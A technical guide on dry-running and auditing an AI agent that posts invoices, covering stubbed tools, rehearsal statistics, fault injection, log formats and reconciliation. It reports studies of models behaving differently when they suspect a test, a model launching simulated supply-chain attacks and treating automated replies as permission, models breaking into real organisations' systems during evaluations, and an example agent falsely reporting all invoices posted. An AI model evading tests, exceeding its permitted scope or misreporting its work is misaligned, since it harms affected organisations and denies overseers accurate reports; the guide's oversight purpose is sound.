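If someone puts a tool on the wrong list and the wrapper lets a write through, the ledger will still reject it because the agent's credentials are read-only. Kubernetes's own dry run lacks this protection because it requires the same permissions as the real change. Reads carry some risk too, since the agent could put confidential details in a web search query, which goes to an outside company. The `pending` list prevents the false loop described earlier by adding stubbed postings to what the agent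 reads from the ledger.

Every log entry carries the word "REHEARSAL" because people confuse dry runs with real ones. In 2020 an rsync user complained on the program's mailing list that the two produced identical-looking output, which had repeatedly left the user puzzling over operations that never happened. Korb (2020), in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync*, replied that with the right option the last line ends in "(DRY RUN)". One label at the end is not enough for an agent's log, because an auditor may receive only an extract. UiPath marks simulated runs both on screen and in the stored trace.

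### Reading the rehearsal log

Before its first live night, an early version of the invoice agent might leave this log:

```
REHEARSAL r-014    40 open invoices

 1     list_invoices    status=open                       ran      40 rows
 2     list_suppliers   fields=all                        ran      1,312 rows
 3     web_search       "central bank USD EUR rate"       ran      5 snippets
 4     insert_row       table=supplier_terms, rate=0.86   stubbed  ok
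 5-21  post_invoice     INV-01 to INV-17                  stubbed  posted
22-27  read_invoice     INV-18  (6 identical calls)       ran      scan unreadable
28     run_shell        "pip install ocr-tools"           blocked  unavailable
29-50  post_invoice     INV-19 to INV-40                  stubbed  posted
51     send_email       to=finance@northfield-supplies    stubbed  sent

Agent's report: "All 40 invoices posted. Summary sent to finance."
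```

A reviewer should look for at least five things:

- A wrong recipient. Line 51 would have sent the summary to the finance department of a supplier. Since the email was a stub, nobody outside the company received it.
- A wrong table. The agent saved the day's exchange rate among the suppliers' payment terms, when it belonged in the table of exchange rates. The stub replied "ok" because the call had the right form.
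- An unexpected tool. Posting invoices doesn't require installing software. The agent reached for the shell after it failed to read a scan, so the operator should decide what it ought to do with an unreadable invoice.
- Loops. Six identical calls with six identical results suggest that the agent has no rule for giving up. A live run could repeat them hundreds of times, and if the repeated call were a write, each repetition might take effect.
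- Excess scope. The agent needed details for at most 40 suppliers and fetched every field for 1,312, possibly including bank accounts. The call changed nothing, so a reviewer who checks only the writes would miss it.

The reviewer should also compare the log with the agent's report. The log contains 39 stubbed postings, 17 before the unreadable scan and 22 after it, but the agent reported 40. The posting for INV-18 is missing, much as the one for invoice 31 later was on the live night. The agent also took its exchange rate from a search snippet in this dry run, and the company could have corrected that before the agent posted anything for real.

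## How well a dry run predicts live behaviour

A single rehearsal can expose a fault, but a clean one is weak evidence that the agent has none. Suppose the invoice agent picks the wrong supplier in 1% of its runs. If the company rehearses 30 times and the runs are independent, the probability that every log is clean is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the company will probably miss the fault. It needs 299 rehearsals for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The live agent runs every night, and over a year the same fault has a 97% chance of occurring.

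Usually the reviewer has clean rehearsals and doesn't know the failure rate. At the conventional 95% confidence level, the highest rate p that is still plausible after n clean runs solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and the solution is close to 3/n. Thirty clean rehearsals therefore leave room for a failure rate of up to about 10%, and 300 for about 1%.

Both calculations require independent runs. If the company rehearses the same 40 invoices 30 times and none is an unreadable scan, the repeats don't test how the agent handles unreadable scans. Repetition does test how much the model's own choices vary, which can be a lot. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the same tasks at temperature 0, the setting that should make its output most repeatable, and about 15% of the correct-or-incorrect labels differed between the two runs. Calls within one run are even less independent. Forty postings in a night share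 one ledger server, so many may time out together if it is overloaded. A reviewer should therefore count separate batches of invoices rather than calls.

Some failures are too rare to appear reliably in any practical number of dry runs. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's method of replaying past conversations with a new model can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI still relies on tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

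### Simulated tools compared with real ones

Even a precise failure rate from rehearsals may be wrong for live runs, because the tools are different. In Gurram's pilot, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. Gurram had decided in advance to treat differences within 10 percentage points as equivalent. The pooled result from 320 pairs of runs passed that test, but the result for GPT-4.1 alone did not. GPT-4.1 fabricated in 23.8% of its simulated runs and about 15% of its real ones, and with only 80 pairs the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points.

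A margin of 10 points is wide when the rate is under 14%, since a live rate almost twice as high would still fall within it. The pilot also counted a fabrication only if no tool call had succeeded, so it could not detect differences in how the models handled the replies they did get. None of its real tools resembled posting to a ledger, so it provides little evidence about agents that change records. In 33 pairs, the model fabricated in only one of the two runs. In 23 of those pairs, the runs had already differed in whether the model called a tool, which looks like ordinary variation between runs.

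In a much larger comparison using ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would commit 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the failures with an AI grader. They then ran the same grader on GPT-5.4's real conversations. Across this and earlier releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15. When a behaviour's frequency changed substantially, the forecasts usually got the direction right. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall, because many of the rates hardly changed.

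The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations through the simulator. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the live rate had to come from the simulated environment. They concluded that a perfect environment would have reduced their largest error to about 2.5-fold. Stubs that imitate real tools can therefore distort the results more than out-of-date test cases do.

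Dry runs predict live behaviour better when the simulated tools are more realistic. OpenAI reports that when it replayed GPT-5.4's own coding sessions with the improved tool simulator described earlier, the misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones. However, each replay covered only the last turn of a session, so small differences had less chance to build up than they would over a full night of postings.

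An outside auditor may have no private logs to replay. OpenAI tested using WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead and found that 95% of the resulting forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. Such forecasts can distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but are too rough to show whether a failure will happen monthly or yearly.

Some dry runs also simulate the people an agent deals with. *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, uses a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 such simulators and found that the simulators made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates. But a study by Seshadri and colleagues, reviewed in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on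 moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. Switching simulators changed the success rate by up to 9 points. The invoice agent seldom talks to anyone, but if it emails a supplier about a missing reference number, a stub that answers promptly and politely is a poor substitute for the real one.

### Agents that recognise a test

The model may notice that it is in a dry run and act differently as a result. A supplier named "Test Ltd" or a ledger that answers every request instantly could be enough of a clue. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which models at a fictional company could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. Anthropic did not assign these beliefs, so other differences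 between the runs may explain part of the gap. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported stronger evidence of cause and effect. They edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the belief that the situation was a test, and the models covertly broke rules less often when the belief was present.

Those models are now out of date, but the problem remains. In 2026 OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost all the tasks from conventional coding benchmarks. Dry runs based on real work therefore seem to give a model far fewer clues that it is being tested than invented scenarios do.

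Newer models more often notice that they are being evaluated. In the simulated coding tasks that OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed this awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original live sessions was 0.76%, but several models had produced those sessions, so the simulation may not account for the whole difference. In Apollo's purpose-built scenarios, the rate at a high reasoning setting was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

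Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, and OpenAI checked whether this was because the models recognised that they were being tested. After OpenAI removed every task on which either model mentioned being evaluated, the reduction was about 57%, so recognition that the models wrote down does not explain the improvement. Recognition that they didn't write down could still explain it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes this kind of check less dependable.

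The invoice company can give the agent fewer clues that it is in a dry run by replaying last month's real invoices and making its stubs respond at the ledger's normal speed. The word "REHEARSAL" should appear only in the harness's log, where the agent can't read it.

### AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

Despite these problems, rehearsals can uncover serious faults. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models wrote every tool reply, so Astra could not reach any real system. The exercises tested whether Astra would stay within the task or launch a supply-chain attack on the simulated internet by tampering with unrelated open-source software that other people's programs depend on.

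AISI published its findings on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack 29.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3% of the time, while GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so the figures don't describe the product customers use.

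The simulation also let AISI compare different instructions. In results that OpenAI had included in Astra's system card earlier that month, the model attacked in 60 of 499 runs when AISI did not tell it whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the model attacked in 2 of 500. That is a large improvement from an easy change, but the result is still compatible with a true rate above 1%.

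Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. An agent that posts invoices overnight could face the same situation if it asks a question when nobody is available to answer. The harness should reply that the action is on hold until morning, and a dry run can test whether the agent then waits.

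AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that Astra may have recognised the test. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified a target as fake, the test is weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. However, models in earlier incidents had wrongly decided that real systems were simulated before they acted out of bounds. AISI also based its scenario on attacks that models had already carried out, and it considers finding unprecedented failures an unsolved problem.

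### Rehearsals that reached real systems

AISI's simulation had no connection to the outside world, and Anthropic believed the same of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how models in those tests gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

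The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's clock said 2026.
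- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic warns against reading this as a controlled comparison of the models. The incidents do show that a model can mistake live systems for a test, as well as the reverse. Telling the invoice agent that it is in a rehearsal could therefore make matters worse, because the agent would have less reason to be careful if the wrapper let a real posting through.

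The incidents were also hard to find. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were involved, so someone reading a random thousand would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

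Testing the barrier beforehand is much easier than searching for breaches afterwards. Anthropic says it could have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests began and monitor the logs as they ran. The invoice company could start each rehearsal by trying to reach an outside address and trying to write a dummy entry to the ledger with the agent's credentials. If either attempt succeeds, the harness should cancel the rehearsal.

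A test can also have live internet access by design. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. The agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An operator who needs that much realism should take the same precautions as for any other live run.

A misconfiguration can also distort the result of a test that stays contained. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a December exercise in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. A mistake in the router's settings gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. They might have succeeded without it, but the exercise no longer measured how well the network's outer defences worked.

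### Drift between rehearsal and live run

A dry run that is accurate in March may be misleading by December if the company has changed the agent's instructions, the ledger's supplier has changed its error messages, or new kinds of invoice have arrived. OpenAI says past conversations may not resemble future ones because of product changes, new tools, world events and the seasons. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, this kind of shift mattered less than the flaws in the simulator, and Williams and colleagues could reduce it by using the most recent conversations. But they were forecasting only one model generation ahead, from a very large supply of fresh data. A company that does one dry run and then uses its agent for a year doesn't have that advantage.

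The company should therefore store the versions of the model, harness, instructions and tool descriptions with each rehearsal log, and rehearse again when any of them changes. Some changes come without notice, so it also helps to compare each night's live run with the rehearsals. Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison by running the same graders before and after release. For the invoice agent, simple counts may be enough. The rehearsal shown earlier used 51 calls for 40 invoices, so a night with 150 calls would be worth checking even if the agent's summary looked normal.

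Totals can hide a problem, though. On the night of the double posting, the log contained the expected 40 posting calls. The unusual entry was the timeout on invoice 23, an error that had never occurred in the dry runs.

### Injecting failures

The rehearsals never timed out because the stub always returned "posted". More rehearsals would not have helped, because the stub made a timeout impossible and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound only on the rate of failures that can occur in rehearsal.

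To produce it, the stub has to fail on purpose. A timeout can mean that the request never reached the ledger, or that the ledger saved the invoice and the reply got lost. A stub can imitate both:

```
function post_invoice_stub(call, fault):
    if fault == "request lost":
        return error("timeout")          # nothing saved
    ledger.append(call.invoice_id, call.amount)
    if fault == "reply lost":
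        return error("timeout")          # saved, but the agent sees an error
    return ok("posted")
```

In each rehearsal, the harness picks one invoice and applies a fault to the first attempt to post it, losing either the request or the reply. The agent sees the same error in both cases, so it can't tell from the error whether posting again is safe. It has to check the ledger first, so the stub for reading entries must use the same simulated ledger as the stub for posting them. An agent that simply posts again will correctly post the invoice if the request was lost, but will create a duplicate if only the reply was lost.

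After the run, the harness should check that the ledger contains exactly one entry for each invoice number. A check that only looks for a correct entry would pass the duplicate, as Mansoor and colleagues' success condition did.

Injected faults also make rehearsals far more efficient. If the ledger loses at most one reply a night, the chance of a duplicate on a given night is

P(duplicate) = P(reply lost) × P(agent posts again | reply lost)

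The company can use the ledger's records to estimate how often a reply is lost, and rehearsals to estimate how often a lost reply leads to a duplicate. Suppose the ledger loses a reply on one night in 25, and 30 rehearsals with an injected lost reply produce no duplicates. The chance that a lost reply leads to a duplicate is then at most about 10%, so the chance of a duplicate on a given night is at most about 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, or one night in 250. If faults occurred only at their natural rate, the company would need about 750 rehearsals without a duplicate to reach the same bound.

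This estimate holds only if the agent responds to the artificial error as it would to a real one, so the error's wording and format matter. *MCP-Persona* compared its simulated tools with 14 real ones from the workplace software Lark, using 50 recorded sessions, half of which had failed. Stubs based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. Stubs based on observed behaviour scored roughly three times as high on two measures of similarity to the real replies. The invoice company should therefore copy its timeout message from a real log, if it has one.

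The reviewer also has to check that each fault took effect. When Gurram injected wrong arguments, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across all pairs of runs. It rose more, from 26.3% to 71.0%, where the altered call ran without an error, partly because many of the other runs had no working call to alter. Similarly, if the harness is set to lose the reply for invoice 18 but the agent never tries to post that invoice, the rehearsal doesn't count towards the 30.

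## Logging tool calls and checking them against the systems the agent changed

Only records from the live run, not dry runs, can show what happened to invoices 23 and 31. Each posting request passed through several programs on its way to the ledger, each of which can keep a log. The logs differ in how much of the request they record and in whether the agent could have written to them.

### Five places to keep a log

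| Logging point | What it captures | What it misses | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console output | Text that programs print while they run | Anything a program doesn't print | Yes, because the agent often wrote the program |
| Harness transcript | The calls the model requests and the replies it receives | What a script does internally, and anything that happens after the harness stops waiting | Yes, if the agent's tools can reach the file |
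| Gateway between agent and tools | Requests and replies that pass through it, including those from scripts | Local file changes and traffic that takes another route | No, if it runs on another machine under its own credentials |
| Tool provider's log | Requests that reach the provider, and its replies | Requests that never arrive | Only by making requests |
| System of record | Changes that took effect | Reads, failed attempts and, unless it keeps a history, values that somebody later overwrote | Usually yes, because the job requires it |

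A gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's requests, records them and forwards them to the tools. It is most useful when the agent can run scripts. Suppose the agent writes a script that posts 40 invoices to a ledger, then runs it with one shell command. The harness transcript contains a single call and whatever the script printed. The gateway's log contains 40 posting requests, provided the network lets the script reach the ledger only through the gateway.

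A gateway's log can also help narrow down the cause of a timeout. If the ledger's reply about invoice 23 got lost between the gateway and the harness, the gateway's log contains "posted" and the transcript contains an error. If the reply never reached the gateway, both contain an error, and someone has to check the ledger.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common log format for agents. An agent with no verified identity, or only a self-signed one, may record its own actions. For other agents, Sharif recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway or a helper process that intercepts the agent's actions. The proposal defines an agent as the whole software system that uses the model, so an ordinary harness transcript seems to count as self-recording. This view is stricter than most operators', but it makes sense if the harness runs on the same machine as the agent's shell,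 since a stray command could then overwrite the transcript.

For the invoice company, the harness transcript and a ledger export are probably enough as long as the agent can act only through a few fixed tools. If the agent gets a shell, the company also needs a gateway.

### Why console output is weak evidence

Agents with a shell produce a lot of console output, and it is easy to mistake for a record of events. But whoever wrote the program chose the text, and with a coding agent that is often the agent itself. Given 40 files, this script prints "uploaded 40 files" even if every upload fails:

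```python
for f in files:
    try:
        upload(f)
    except Exception:
        pass                      # ignore the error and carry on
print(f"uploaded {len(files)} files")
```

An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive anyone. Programmers often write scripts that skip errors so that one bad file doesn't stop the rest. The script may then print a success message even though some files failed, and the agent repeats that message in its report. An auditor who searches the transcript for confirmation will find the same message.

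The exit status is a little better. This is a number that a program returns to the shell when it ends, and zero means success. The script above returns zero because it ignored its own errors. Even when a program does return an error, the way the agent runs it can hide the failure:

```
python post_invoices.py | tail -n 5
```

This command sends the script's output to `tail`, which shows only the last five lines. This is useful to agents because long output takes up space in the conversation. By default, though, Bash returns the exit status of the last program in a pipeline. If the script crashes after 12 invoices, `tail` still succeeds and the harness records an exit status of zero. Bash's `pipefail` setting makes the whole pipeline fail if any program in it fails, so the operator should turn it on in the agent's shell.

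Harnesses also shorten long output before passing it to the model. If the harness removed the error about invoice 13, neither the model nor a reader of the transcript will see it unless the harness saves the full text elsewhere.

Console output is useful for working out why something failed, since error messages often include the cause. To check whether 40 files arrived, though, a reviewer should list the files at the destination and compare their contents with the originals.

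### What each record needs

A good record of the first attempt to post invoice 23 might look like this:

```json
{ "run_id": "night-0412",  "call_id": "call_0128",
  "agent": "invoice-poster",  "started_by": "schedule owned by m.ortiz",
  "model": "vendor-model-2026-09",  "config_version": "14",
  "tool": "post_invoice",
  "arguments": { "supplier_id": "S-118", "invoice_id": "INV-23",
                 "amount": 640.00, "currency": "EUR" },
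  "started": "02:21:40.112Z",  "ended": "02:22:10.115Z",
  "result": null,  "error": "timeout",
  "approval": "standing rule 7: invoices under 5,000 EUR" }
```

The run and call identifiers let an auditor connect this record to other logs. The record also names a person, because someone must be accountable for a scheduled job. The configuration version covers the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, so an auditor can tell which dry runs apply to that night's run.

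The log should record the arguments the tool received, which may differ from those the model wrote if other software changed the call on its way. Anthropic's agent development kit, for instance, lets an operator's code modify a call before it runs, according to its documentation. If the two versions differ, the harness should keep both, because comparing them can help show whether a mistake came from the model or from the software that changed the call.

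The error field needs a separate value for timeouts, because a log that listed them as failures would be wrong about invoice 23. Sharif's format has different outcome codes for failures and timeouts.

If the harness logs a call only after it returns, a crash in the middle of a posting leaves no record of that posting. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires two records for any action that changes an outside system. The first, logged before the action, contains the decision to allow it, and the second contains the result. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent that handles server incidents, describes a similar pair of start and end events that share a call identifier. If a start event has no matching end event, somebody should check the call's effect.

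### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so that one company's software can read logs produced by another's. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a span for each tool an agent runs. It recommends recording the tool's name and the call identifier, and requires an error type if the call fails. The arguments and the result are optional, and the software leaves them out unless the operator asks for them.

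With the default settings, the invoice company would have 40 spans showing that `post_invoice` ran, one of them marked as a timeout, but no invoice numbers. OpenTelemetry's default of omitting arguments and results is reasonable because they may contain sensitive information. It suits engineers who want to know why a service is slow, but an auditor needs those optional fields.

Monitoring software can also omit tool calls that an audit needs. Tools often run in the application's own code, where automatic instrumentation may not reach them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing spans by hand. If they forget a tool, its calls won't appear in the log. Monitoring systems commonly keep only a sample of spans to save money. In a sampled log, the missing call for invoice 31 would not show that the agent never made it, so the company should turn sampling off for any tool that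 changes records.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Field names may still change, so the version of the conventions is worth storing with the log.

The full list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes the agent's identity and version, but nothing for an approval or the person behind a run. The table compares the published fields with those in Sharif's proposal and Microsoft's log.

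| Field | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Recommended | Required | Yes |
| Agent version | Available | Required | Not listed |
| Responsible person | None | Only if someone overrides the agent | Not listed |
| Model | Available | Optional | Yes, in separate events for model calls |
| Arguments | Optional | Fingerprint only | In full |
| Result | Optional, for successful calls | Fingerprint only | In full |
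| Approval | None | Record of the decision before the action | Separate event for each human decision |

Only Microsoft's log would let the finance team search for an invoice number without further setup. None of the three has a standard field for recording who scheduled an unattended run, so the company would have to add its own.

### Hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can report its actions through hooks, which pass the details of an event to a script or send them to a web address. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists events before a tool call, after a successful call, after a failed call and whenever a call needs permission. The details sent before a shell command runs include the tool's name and the full text of the command. An operator who sends all these details to a server that the agent can't log in to has a basic audit log.

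The agent can start subagents, each of which handles part of a job. Their tool calls trigger the same hooks, and the data includes an identifier for the subagent, which lets an auditor tell which agent made each call.

An operator can define hooks in a settings file inside the project folder, where the agent also edits files. If the agent has permission to change that file, it could switch off its own logging, perhaps by accident while cleaning up files. Administrators can prevent this by defining the hooks in centrally managed settings, which changes to user or project settings can't remove or disable. Another hook reports changes to configuration files during a session, so the log can include attempts to alter the settings.

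The hooks don't run when the agent calls the tool that ends a conversation, which hardly matters for an invoice agent. A larger gap affects every harness log. If the agent runs a script, the hook receives the command but not the individual requests the script makes. Kim and colleagues also copy the session transcript, but the transcript omits those requests too.

Claude Code can also export its activity in OpenTelemetry's format, and Anthropic lists a log event for every prompt, model request and tool result. Last9's *Claude Code*, documentation from a monitoring company, also describes an event for each permission decision. According to Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its agents, such an event records "accept" or "reject" and the source of the decision, which may be a setting, a hook or a user. The source is useful for checking overnight runs, because nearly every acceptance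 should come from a setting or a hook, and any that came from a user during the night needs an explanation.

Each Cowork event also has a number that goes up by one or more with every event in a session, so an auditor can order the events even if several share a timestamp.

### Joining the logs

tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a post on a personal engineering blog, uses an invented example to show how hard it can be to combine logs. A user asks an agent to send a quarterly report to the company's chief financial officer. The chat program, the agent, the email tool and the email provider each log the request under their own identifier, and none of them passes its identifier on. Six hours after a regulator asks whether the user authorised the email, three engineers are still matching entries by user and approximate time.

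The author argues that each log may be fine on its own, but the regulator needs three facts together: what the user asked for, what the agent decided to do and what the tool did. The agent chose the attachment and the recipient's address, so the user may have authorised an email but not that particular one.

Matching the invoice agent's calls to ledger entries by approximate time is unreliable, even though the agent has only one user. Clocks on different machines differ slightly, and the ledger may record when it saved an entry rather than when the request arrived. The two attempts at invoice 23 had identical arguments and were close together in time. Without a shared identifier, an auditor can guess that the earlier ledger entry belongs to the earlier call, but can't rule out that a clerk made one of the entries by hand.

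The blog post's remedy is a single transaction identifier that every system logs. For a long run, the company needs both a run identifier for the whole night and a call identifier for each posting. The harness should create both, because a model might miscopy or reuse one. The harness sends them with the request, and the ledger saves them in a reference field beside the entry.

If an outside service doesn't store the operator's identifier, as some don't, the harness should save the service's own identifier, such as the message number an email provider returns. But if the reply is lost, the harness doesn't receive that identifier, and this is when the company most needs it. A separate draft at the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, proposes passing audit information from one system to the next so that an auditor can connect a person's intent with the authorisation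 and the action.

### Matching invoice by invoice

The finance team can now reconcile the night's logs, which means matching each logged call with the contents of the system of record. Counting comes first because it is quick, but here it wrongly suggests that the records match, since the total is 40 in the trace, the ledger and the summary.

The team then groups everything by invoice number:

| Invoice | On the list of open invoices | Posting calls | Replies of "posted" | Ledger entries |
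|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the other 38 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| INV-23 | 1 | **2** | 1 | **2** |
| INV-31 | 1 | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 39 | 40 |

The totals match because the extra entry for invoice 23 makes up for the missing one for invoice 31. Only the count of "posted" replies differs, at 39, because the first call for invoice 23 timed out. This could mislead a reviewer, who might think that one posting failed at first and then take the 40 ledger entries as proof that it went through after all.

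Comparing the trace with the ledger, even call by call, won't reveal that the agent posted invoice 23 twice and missed invoice 31. The records match, because the trace has two calls for invoice 23, the ledger has two entries for it, and neither has anything for invoice 31. To catch these errors, the team has to compare both records with the list of invoices the agent should have posted, and check that each invoice has exactly one entry.

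The harness should take its own copy of the open invoices before the agent starts. If the team instead uses the list that the agent fetched during the run, any invoice that the agent's search left out will be missing from every column.

Accountants also compare totals. If invoice 23 was for €640 and invoice 31 for €2,150, the new ledger entries add up to €1,510 less than the open invoices. The difference would alert the team to a problem but not identify the invoices. If both invoices were for the same amount, as monthly fees often are, the totals would match and the team would miss the problem.

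A short program can do the full comparison every morning:

```
expected = invoices open before the run             # the harness's own copy
calls    = posting calls in the trace for this run
entries  = ledger entries made since the run began

for each invoice number in expected, calls or entries:
    if not in expected:              report "nobody asked for this posting"
    if no ledger entry:              report "missing"
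    if more than one ledger entry:   report "duplicate"
    if amount or currency differs:   report "wrong value"
    if an entry has no call:         report "posted by something else"
```

The loop runs over all three lists because each can contain an invoice that the others lack. The last check would find postings by a clerk, by another program or by a script that the harness didn't log. Not every report means a fault, since clerks are allowed to post invoices. The program should wait until the ledger has finished processing the night's work, or it may report an invoice as missing because its entry isn't visible yet.

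This matching works because every invoice has a number that exists outside the agent. Matching is harder when an agent rewrites documents or answers customers, because nobody has a list of the correct results. The company could still compare the summary email's recipient and time with the mail server's records, but it would have to check separately whether the text is correct.

### Preventing the duplicate

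Reconciliation finds a duplicate the next morning, when a payment may already be on its way. An idempotency key can stop the ledger from creating it. The key is a label that identifies the intended change rather than the attempt, so a second attempt carries the same key as the first. The ledger refuses to make two entries with the same key:

```
function post_invoice(call):
    key = fingerprint(call.supplier_id, call.invoice_id)

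    in a single transaction:
        old = ledger entry with this key, if there is one
        if old exists and old.amount == call.amount:
            return old.reply                     # add nothing
        if old exists:
            return error("already posted with a different amount")
        add new entry with this key
    return "posted"
```

When the agent retried invoice 23, the ledger would have found the key and returned its original reply without adding an entry. The agent wouldn't have needed to know whether its first attempt had worked.

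The ledger would also have ended the night with 39 entries. The company would have noticed from the total alone that invoice 31 was missing, since no duplicate would have offset it in the count.

A retry must use the same key as the original call. If the harness makes a new key for each call, the ledger posts the invoice twice. The same can happen if the model invents the key. Building the key from the supplier and invoice number avoids both problems. It also prevents a duplicate when the agent loses its record of the first attempt and starts again, which the single-use token in the preview-and-commit design couldn't do by itself. The key includes the supplier because two suppliers can use the same invoice number.

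The ledger has to save the key and the entry together. If it saved the entry first and crashed before saving the key, the retry would create a duplicate. It must also require unique keys, in case two requests arrive at the same moment and neither finds an existing entry. Clerks sometimes cancel an entry and post the invoice again on purpose, so the company needs a way to issue a new key for a correction.

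Many systems don't accept idempotency keys, so the agent or harness must look for an existing entry before trying again. That is less safe because, as Mansoor and colleagues pointed out, a saved change may not be visible right away.

### Full records and privacy

The trace used for this reconciliation also contains suppliers' names, bank details, prices and perhaps passwords from shell commands. If a supplier is a sole trader, much of this is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A complete copy of every tool call, in a system that many engineers can search, is hard to justify under either rule.

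OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the text of prompts and replies: leave it out, put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the spans. It recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data, because the operator can then restrict who reads the text. The same arrangement works for tool arguments, letting engineers see that a call timed out while only an auditor can open the arguments.

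Redaction removes sensitive values before the harness writes the log. The company should keep the fields needed for the reconciliation, which are the supplier number, invoice number, amount and currency. The harness can remove the bank account number, or keep its last four digits so that a reviewer can still notice a change of account. Listing the fields to keep is safer than listing the fields to remove, as with the rehearsal wrapper's lists of tools.

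Hashing replaces a value with a fixed-length fingerprint. Anyone who has the original can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it matches. Sharif's format uses hashes and prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log. An operator who needs the raw data must keep it in a separate system and link it to the log by record number.

That makes reconciliation harder. The proposal combines all the arguments of a call into one fingerprint, so an auditor can't search for invoice 31. The auditor could compute the fingerprint of a correct posting and look for that, but if the agent had used an exchange rate of 0.861 instead of 0.86, the fingerprint would be completely different and the invoice would seem to be missing. In practice, the company would need the separate store.

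Hashing also protects privacy less than the proposal suggests. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a fingerprint to recover the content, but someone can sometimes guess the content and check the guess against the fingerprint. Suppose an employee knows every argument of a posting except the amount. There are only ten million possible amounts up to €100,000.00, and a laptop can compute all their fingerprints and find the match in under a minute. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret, without which the employee can't test guesses.

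The same problem affects deletion. When a person asks a company to erase their data, Sharif's format replaces the record with a marker that preserves its number and time. Sharif also recommends keeping the fingerprint as proof that the content once existed. If the content is easy to guess, the fingerprint preserves part of it. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law, so the company may have to keep the accounting entry even when it must delete the copy in the agent's log.

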